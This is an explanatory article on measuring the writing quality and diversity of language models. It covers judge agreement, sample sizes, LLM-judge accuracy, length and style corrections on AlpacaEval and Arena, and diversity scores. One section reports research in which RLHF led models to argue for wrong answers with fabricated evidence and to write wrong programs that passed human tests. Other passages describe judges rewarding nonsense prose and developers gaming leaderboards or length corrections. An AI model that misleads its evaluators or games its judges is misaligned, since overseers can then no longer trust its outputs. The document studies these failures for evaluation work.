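Kappa is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. On writing quality, it was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. If both passages in a pair were equally popular, chance agreement would be 50%, so two experts would agree about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. The general readers' preference as a group was still real, since they clearly leaned towards AI over 2,850 judgements of quality, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them would choose.

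Readers also had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Experts, unlike general readers, tended to reject passages that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, partly because of their clichés. Training a reward model on the general readers' choices would therefore have done little to make it penalise clichés. A company whose customers are general readers may reasonably care most about their opinion, but it needs some expert readers to notice this kind of decline in quality.

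### What to ask

A judge can score each answer, choose between two answers or use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. Scores are simple to collect, but strict and lenient judges use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 7. Choosing between two answers avoids this problem but doesn't show how good either answer is. A win rate of 70% could mean that a good answer usually beat a fair one or that a poor answer usually beat a terrible one. A rubric makes judges more consistent and shows where an answer fell short, but only on the points its author thought to include.

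Readers' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked general readers which passage better captured the original author's style, the readers had no clear preference, but they favoured AI when asked which was better written. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, note that AI works often get better ratings than human ones in controlled studies, yet can seem generic and hollow. They asked readers how kitschy stories were and, after accounting for what each reader meant by "kitsch", found that readers judged the AI stories kitschier. A story can be kitschy and still win on overall quality, so an evaluator who suspects a particular fault should ask about it specifically.

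### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose judges compare a model's answers before and after a training run on 1,000 prompts, and prefer the newer answer on 520 of them. The win rate is 52%. Its 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. With p near 50% and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × 0.0158, or 3.1 points. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%, so the test can't distinguish a useful improvement from a slight decline.

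| Comparisons | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

If the true win rate is 52%, a test with 1,000 comparisons will show a statistically significant improvement only about one time in four. Raising that to four times in five takes about 4,900 comparisons. Some evaluators instead compare each version with a third model and subtract one win rate from the other. This is less precise because both win rates have sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points.

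The formula also assumes the comparisons are independent, which they often aren't. If 20 people judge the same 50 pairs, the evaluator has 1,000 judgements but only 50 examples of the model's writing. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per pair and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same pair. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to about 345 independent ones, and the margin grows to 5.3 points.

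A very large number of readers can give a false sense of precision. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. That estimate is very precise for the passages in the quiz, but adding readers would not show whether the result holds for other passages.

### Testing the judges on matched pairs

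An LLM judge makes large samples practical, but it is useful only if it usually picks the answer that good readers would pick. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench to test this on pairs in which neither answer has an obvious mistake. They had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, in genres from poetry to advertising copy, and filtered out about 15% for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. This produced 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

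The researchers then checked how often reward models and LLM judges preferred the same response as the annotators. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of judge | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score (4) | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| General LLM judges (14) | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first (3) | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

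Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older benchmark that puts more weight on factual errors, safety violations and failures to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training teaches reward models mainly to detect errors, and little about creativity or style. If so, preference tuning on fiction would reduce a model's mistakes without otherwise improving its stories, and their quality would appear to plateau.

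That conclusion is plausible, but several of the figures need care. The paper's summary compares 81.8%, the English score of a single model, with the other groups' averages. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, so writing out the reasoning does not by itself ensure a high score. Reasoning made no consistent difference among the general LLM judges. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while the simpler Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%. Two of the score-only reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

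The paper also emphasises how much accuracy varies by genre. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But these scores are consistent with only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs. Samples that small have a margin of error of around 20 points, so some of the variation between genres must be noise. The answer key is also imperfect, since one annotator in three could disagree with it. The responses were only loosely matched for length, and the preferred English responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

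These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs, with a median document length of about 2,179 tokens, in a wider test of judges on long texts. With so few pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this part of the test can detect only large improvements.

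A weak judge can hide a large improvement. Suppose a new model's answer is better on 70% of prompts. A judge that is right 53.9% of the time, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, would report a win rate of 0.7 × 0.539 + 0.3 × 0.461, or 51.6%. Detecting that reliably would take about 8,000 comparisons. A judge with 81.8% accuracy would report 62.7%, which a few hundred comparisons could detect. An evaluator should therefore check the judge against some human choices on the same kind of writing before concluding that a model's writing has stopped improving. If the judge's mistakes favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one, the scores need a correction, because collecting more comparisons would only make the wrong result look more certain.

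### Persuasive errors and literary nonsense

Training can make judges' mistakes more common, because it rewards whatever the judges approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks that do have right answers, which let them compare people's approval with the truth. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test it.

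The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
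|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence, including economic statistics in one example. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. On the questions with the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

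The people worked under tight time limits, and the models were small by current standards, at 7 billion parameters. Experts with more time might have been harder to mislead. But when Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused the problem. Career advice has no answer key that would reveal the same problem, so a rise in approval after preference tuning could mean that the advice is better or that it only sounds better.

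LLM judges can also give high ratings to text that makes little sense. In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, reported that LLM judges praised incoherent literary prose written by OpenAI's newly released GPT-5. He suspected that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models rate highly, but his tests of the judges could not show how OpenAI had trained the model.

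Heilig has since repeated the work with newer models, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, then made increasingly absurd versions by adding film-noir atmosphere, technical jargon and references to the body. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The models consistently rated nonsense higher than the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated example ended with "Photons whispering prayers". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

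Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Star that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. Obscure writing does impress some human readers, and a fair comparison would have people rate the same sentences. The finding matters for training either way, because a model that learns from such a judge will move towards writing nonsense. Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his earlier test phrases a "literary experiment", which he took as a sign that OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. If he is right, evaluators can't rely on published test phrases and should plant new nonsense among the texts their judges score.

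Another way to test a judge is to damage good writing on purpose and see how far the score falls. *What is Good?* (2026) did this with literary texts and a DeepSeek judge, and compared the results with a second model. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only a little, while spoiling the sentence structure lowered them more than any other single change. This suggests that fancy words alone don't earn high marks from these judges, though the models may have recognised some of the texts. The result doesn't contradict Heilig, who tested different models and added strange phrases rather than removing rare words.

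### Flat prose as a default or a limit

The experts in Chakrabarty's experiment may have rejected the prompted models because those models couldn't write well, or because they could but post-training had given them a dull default style. Chakrabarty and colleagues produced evidence on this by fine-tuning one of the models, GPT-4o. They bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They used GPT-4o to describe the content of each excerpt, then fine-tuned a separate copy of it for each author to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They excluded the passages that the test was based on from the training data.

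The experts judged the fine-tuned AI's passage better written 58% of the time (95% interval roughly 52% to 63%), up from about a quarter before fine-tuning. They chose it as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The detection software flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages as AI-written, compared with 97% of the prompted ones.

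This favours the view that flat prose is a default. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so whatever that training did to its prose could be reversed for a median of $81 per author. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on, which would be odd if the model were learning to write from scratch. A prompt with 20 samples of the author's work was not enough to overcome the default.

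But the fine-tuned models learned from an admired author's books, so some of the skill that readers preferred may have come from those books. Each model also wrote only a few hundred words from a detailed outline of a passage by the author, so it did not have to invent or sustain a plot. The result is based on just 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones. The experiment also did not include GPT-4o's base model for comparison, so it can't show that post-training created the dull style.

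Language models may be limited in the substance of the stories they can write. *SAGE* (2026) uses language models to rate 100 English short stories on several aspects of literary quality. AI stories came close to human ones in portraying emotion and psychology, but the gap was about twice as large for cultural critique and philosophical depth. AI stories scored below even commercial genre fiction on every aspect. The study attributes this to the models' lack of any real position on the world, which more literary training would not supply. However, the raters were all language models, whose preferences matched the critics' consensus on 13 of 15 pairs of stories. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The evidence that models can still write good sentences after post-training is stronger than the evidence about whether they can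 write a profound story.

### Measuring a quality that win rates miss

If two models produce text that is equally hard to read, the win rate between them stays at 50%, no matter how hard the text is. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring the text itself. Clark and colleagues, whose length-penalty experiment showed how training can narrow a model's grammar, also counted features that earlier psychological research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include stacked nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), rare word pairs, and inanimate things described as acting like living creatures, such as a conversation "eating its own tail".

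Researchers collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, along with some text from five small open ones, and compared them with human writing of roughly the same kind. All nine recent models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. Some of this might come from the subject matter, so the researchers also machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but makes the wording more common. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the content did not require it. By this test too, nearly all the recent models overused most of the difficult features in chats and coding sessions. The differences were smaller in essays.

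Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, which could make even good writing look needlessly difficult. But text from the small Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model family, changed little on rare word sequences, so translation alone doesn't explain the effect. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model. This is good evidence that post-training makes language harder to read, although it comes from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and the base model wrote only essays.

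*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) also compares human and AI text, and finds that AI text uses longer and rarer words and has a higher predicted reading time per word, even though each word is on average 6.5% less surprising given the words before it. This need not contradict Clark and colleagues' finding that AI text contains more unusual word sequences, because they checked sequences of two or three words against human writing, whereas surprisal depends on the preceding context. Neither result comes from observing readers. A developer could easily count such features after every training run, but would still need to time readers or test their comprehension to learn whether a change in these features made the text harder to understand.

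## Correcting scores for length and style

Post-training often makes a model's answers longer and adds headings, lists and bold type. Judges tend to like these features, so a higher win rate may come from better content, from length and formatting, or from both. An evaluator can estimate the effect of length and formatting and subtract it, but the estimate depends on assumptions that don't always hold.

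### How strongly judges favour long answers

In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred answers that had richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. These are correlations, and some of the longer answers were probably better.

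LLM judges have a similar preference. In AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how the baseline model scored against its own ordinary answers when one sentence in the prompt changed. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

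Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five newer LLM judges. Most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, so evaluators need to estimate the bias separately for each judge.

Length bias may matter little when the models differ greatly in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of judges for spoken answers, tested for it in pairs that people had rated as ties. Every judge leaned towards the longer answer, but the ranking hardly changed because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour particular models. These conditions may not hold when a developer compares a model before and after a training run. The two versions are likely to produce many near-ties, and if the training lengthened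 the answers, the bias favours the newer version.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. It starts with the judge's verdict on each prompt and the lengths of both answers. A logistic regression then predicts the verdicts from three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(quality + length + prompt)

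- **Quality** is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, and is the same for every prompt.
- **Length** is φ · tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length on this prompt, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is a weight fitted for each model.
- **Prompt** allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others for the baseline, and that this matters more for some models than others.

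The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It equals 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer, 0.96 at two and almost 1 at three.

The regression can separate length from quality because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often on prompts where its answer is longer relative to the baseline's, φ rises. If every answer were longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the data could not show whether the model won because of its length or its quality.

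The last step is to set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning on each prompt and average the results. Suppose the quality term is 0.2, the prompt term is zero and φ is 0.79. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.79 × 0.76, or 0.6.

- Raw win rate: logistic(0.2 + 0.6) = logistic(0.8) = 69%
- Corrected win rate: logistic(0.2) = 55%

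Length accounts for 14 of the 19 points by which the model's raw win rate exceeds 50%. If the same model wrote answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the length contribution would be −0.6 and the raw win rate would be 40%, but the corrected rate would still be 55%.

In practice the correction removes much of the effect of length, but not all of it. Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same instructions to be concise or detailed:

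| Model | Raw win rate: concise, ordinary, detailed | Corrected win rate: concise, ordinary, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

Claude 2.1's corrected score still varies by 12 points. Part of that may be a real difference in quality, because a brief answer can leave out something useful.

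The correction also changed the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

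### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS launched the site, which later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It scores models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to the votes.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to that fit: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. Arena fits a single weight for each style feature across all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model.

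Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. At the weight for length, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would beat an equally good one about 56% of the time. A feature's weight depends on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

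| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Many models had nearly equal scores, so a small change could move a model several places. With style controlled, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, and LMSYS offered this as an explanation for GPT-4o-mini's high original rank. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes Arena-Hard as a fixed benchmark of 500 items with an LLM judge and no human votes. Arena-Hard also offers a style-controlled score, which uses the same method and features.

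A positive tone also wins votes, as length and formatting do. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of Arena answers, then added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the added features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own.

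### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta had released Llama 4 earlier that month. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the downloadable Maverick was a different model, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

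LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company had labelled the model experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

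AINews reported that the public version of Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena scored it. The gap between the two versions shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters. The tuning may have changed the substance of the answers as well as their style, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A developer may still test several unreleased variants under code names, but for an early leaderboard score, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

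The new votes matter because a developer who tests many variants and releases the highest scorer is partly choosing the luckiest. In reply to critics who had suggested a gain of 100 points or more, LMArena gave its own estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the advantage shrinks to nothing as votes accumulate. None of these rules stops a developer from tuning the model it releases to please voters, so the scores still need a correction for style.

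In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. In August 2025, it had made uncorrected scores the default again on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also uses evidence from users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files a model produces or ask it to try again.

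### Where the correction removes too much

A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful content. If a tenant asks how to end a lease early, an answer that covers the notice period, the deposit and the penalty clause is longer and better than one that covers only the notice period. Setting the length term to zero removes some of the credit for the extra content. In the worked example, if half of the 0.6 length contribution came from useful content, the fair win rate would be logistic(0.5), or 62%, between the raw 69% and the corrected 55%.

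Some judges can tell content from padding. When *Judging the Judges* compared complete answers with truncated ones, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o also marked down answers padded with filler. For judges like these, much of the apparent preference for length may be justified, and fully correcting for it would penalize longer answers too much.

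Scale AI's leaderboard corrects for formatting and loading time. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. This correction is easy to defend because o3 often returned plain text where other models returned formatted text, which Scale AI attributes to a quirk of the interface through which it reached the model. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. This correction is harder to defend because a model that reasons for longer may really give a more thorough answer, and the correction would then penalise it for something users were right to value.

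Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. Their best evidence that the correction is useful in practice is that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The Arena ranking came from human votes not yet corrected for style. If length had mostly reflected quality that people value, correcting for it should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that the judge's scores favored length more than people's votes did, as Saito and colleagues had found. The evidence is moderate, because the increase falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07), and a better overall ranking doesn't show that the correction is right for any particular model.

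### Where it removes too little

A regression corrects only for the features it includes. Style control in 2024 did not correct for the advantage of a cheerful tone until Chen, Chiang and colleagues measured it. AlpacaEval's length correction would not correct for the high ratings that some GPT models give to nonsensical literary phrases, since these phrases can be short. Developers who train a model against a length-corrected judge should expect it to learn other features that raise the judge's scores.

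Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost, but the regression attributed those losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models that weren't gaming the correction. A milder method still works. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for.

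Defenders of the method can argue that evaluators can repair these faults by adding any feature they can measure, as Arena has done repeatedly. LMSYS called its first version only a first step and planned randomised trials to measure the causal effects of length and formatting. The weights also seem reasonably stable, at least over the three months of votes in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. But someone has to notice a feature before adding it, and each addition risks removing credit for something valuable. For example, a warm tone may add nothing to an answer about tax but be part of what makes a good reply to someone who has just lost a parent.

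### When to report both scores

The raw score better predicts which answer people would choose, but the corrected score is usually a better measure of whether the content improved. An evaluator should report both whenever a training run has changed the length or formatting of answers. Arena, for example, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control.

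Suppose a run raises a model's raw win rate against its previous version from 50% to 60%, but the rate corrected for length is 51%. The extra length may be padding or useful detail, and the regression doesn't show which. The evaluator could have readers mark which added passages they would keep. Another option is to give both versions the same word limit and compare them again. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends something similar because many prompts have no obvious right length. A word limit also suits fiction, because writing a 300-word story is a different task from writing a 2,000-word one, and a statistical adjustment between them means little.

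If the raw rate falls while the corrected rate rises, the model's answers have probably become shorter without getting worse. A developer who looked only at the raw rate might reject that version, although many users would welcome shorter answers.

Both scores depend on the same judge, so neither reveals mistakes the judge misses. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Correcting for length and style does not detect a false statement in a short, plainly formatted answer, so evaluators have to check the facts separately.

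## Measuring how varied the answers are

To detect narrowing, an evaluator has to collect many answers to each prompt and compare them with one another. Win rates don't measure it, even after a correction for length and style. Researchers disagree mostly about which differences between answers should count.

### Collecting the answers

The evaluator first needs prompts for which variety is desirable. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that sameness is a fault only on some tasks. They sort tasks into eight categories, including some where the answers should agree, and define what counts as a meaningful difference in each. Ten solutions to an equation should reach the same number but may use different methods. Ten short stories should differ in plot, genre or setting, not just in wording. If a model used to give three different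 limits for the safe dose of a painkiller and now always gives the correct one, its answers have become less varied but better.

The next step is to sample the same number of answers from each model, typically 10 to 50 per prompt, with the same instructions and sampling settings. The main settings are temperature, which controls randomness, and top-p, which restricts each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

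The next step is to remove the bad answers, because otherwise a model that wrote random words would look the most varied. This can leave the models with different numbers of answers. If 45 of one model's 50 answers are good and only 20 of another's are, the first model has more chances to produce something different. It therefore helps to report both the number of different good answers per 50 samples, which shows what a user would get, and the variety within equal-sized random sets of good answers, which shows whether the good answers themselves have become more alike. Post-training can raise one of these and lower the other.

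### What the measures count

The simplest measures count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number of sequences. For example, two answers to a request for a metaphor might be "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief". They contain six word pairs, of which four are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. If the second answer were "Hours flow past like water in a stream", all ten word pairs would be different and distinct-2 would rise to 1, even though both answers would then express the same idea. Length also distorts the result, since long texts inevitably repeat common phrases.

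Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. But answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they score high even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas.

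An evaluator can instead sort the answers into groups that a user would regard as equivalent, and count the groups. This is the most natural measure, but the result depends on who or what sorts the answers. It also ignores the size of the groups, so a set of nine river metaphors and one thief metaphor gets the same score as a set with five of each.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, takes account of both similarity and group size. The evaluator makes a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each one is the share of the sample that belongs to one independent kind of answer. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

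Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which gives:

exp(−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25) = exp(0.562) ≈ 1.75

The set contains about 1.75 "effective" answers, on a scale from 1 if all four were identical to 4 if they were all unrelated. If the similarity between a river and a thief is 0, the ten metaphors score 2 when they split five and five, and 1.38 when they split nine and one.

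With embeddings, the similarity between different ideas for the same prompt won't be zero, and is typically about 0.7. If the fourth answer in the example has a similarity of 0.7 to the others, the score falls from 1.75 to 1.41. Four different ideas, all 0.7 similar to one another, score 2.2 instead of 4. A Vendi score is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with another score for the same prompts, number of answers and similarity function.

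*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how sensitive they are to rare answers. In the four-answer example, the score of order 0.5 is 1.87 because it gives the odd answer more weight. The score of infinite order is 1.33 and depends only on the largest group. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. If a model has lost its unusual answers, the loss will show most clearly at a low order.

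### Repetition within and between models

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted groups of equivalent answers. They used 1,100 prompts: 100 they wrote and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, which is higher than most products use. They treated two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names did not count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and used 1,000 of them to train a small language model to group the answers.

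They also calculated a "utility" that combines variety with quality. A reward model scores each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer that repeats an earlier one scores 0. Later answers carry less weight because the calculation assumes an 80% chance that the user asks for another answer each time. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times has a utility of 2.24 out of 10.

| Model | Different answers in 10 | Utility |
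|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Large models generally repeated themselves more than small ones from the same family. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, had one of the lower utilities because many of its answers were poor. The researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the leading models, though the researchers all worked or studied at one university. Asked for the best car of 2023, eight of them named eight different cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. It is less clear whether a model should be as varied as a group, because any one person would probably name the same car each time, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out.

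The sorter was only 79% accurate by one figure in the paper and 71% by another. Its mistakes matter more as the number of groups grows, because an answer counts as new only if the sorter judges it different from a member of every existing group. If the sorter wrongly matched different answers 20% of the time, a new idea would be counted as new against five existing groups only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The benchmark may therefore understate the variety of answers from the most varied models.

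Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used embeddings to compare answers within and between models. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, they reported two visible clusters among the metaphors, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

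Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this is narrowing. Two different ideas for the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7, so the lower end of the range between models is what one would expect if the models' ideas differed. Even a similarity above 0.8 does not prove that two answers share an idea, because 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with answers to unrelated prompts, a comparison that the current version of their paper describes as only a reference for the scale. Even so, in Jiang and colleagues' test with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

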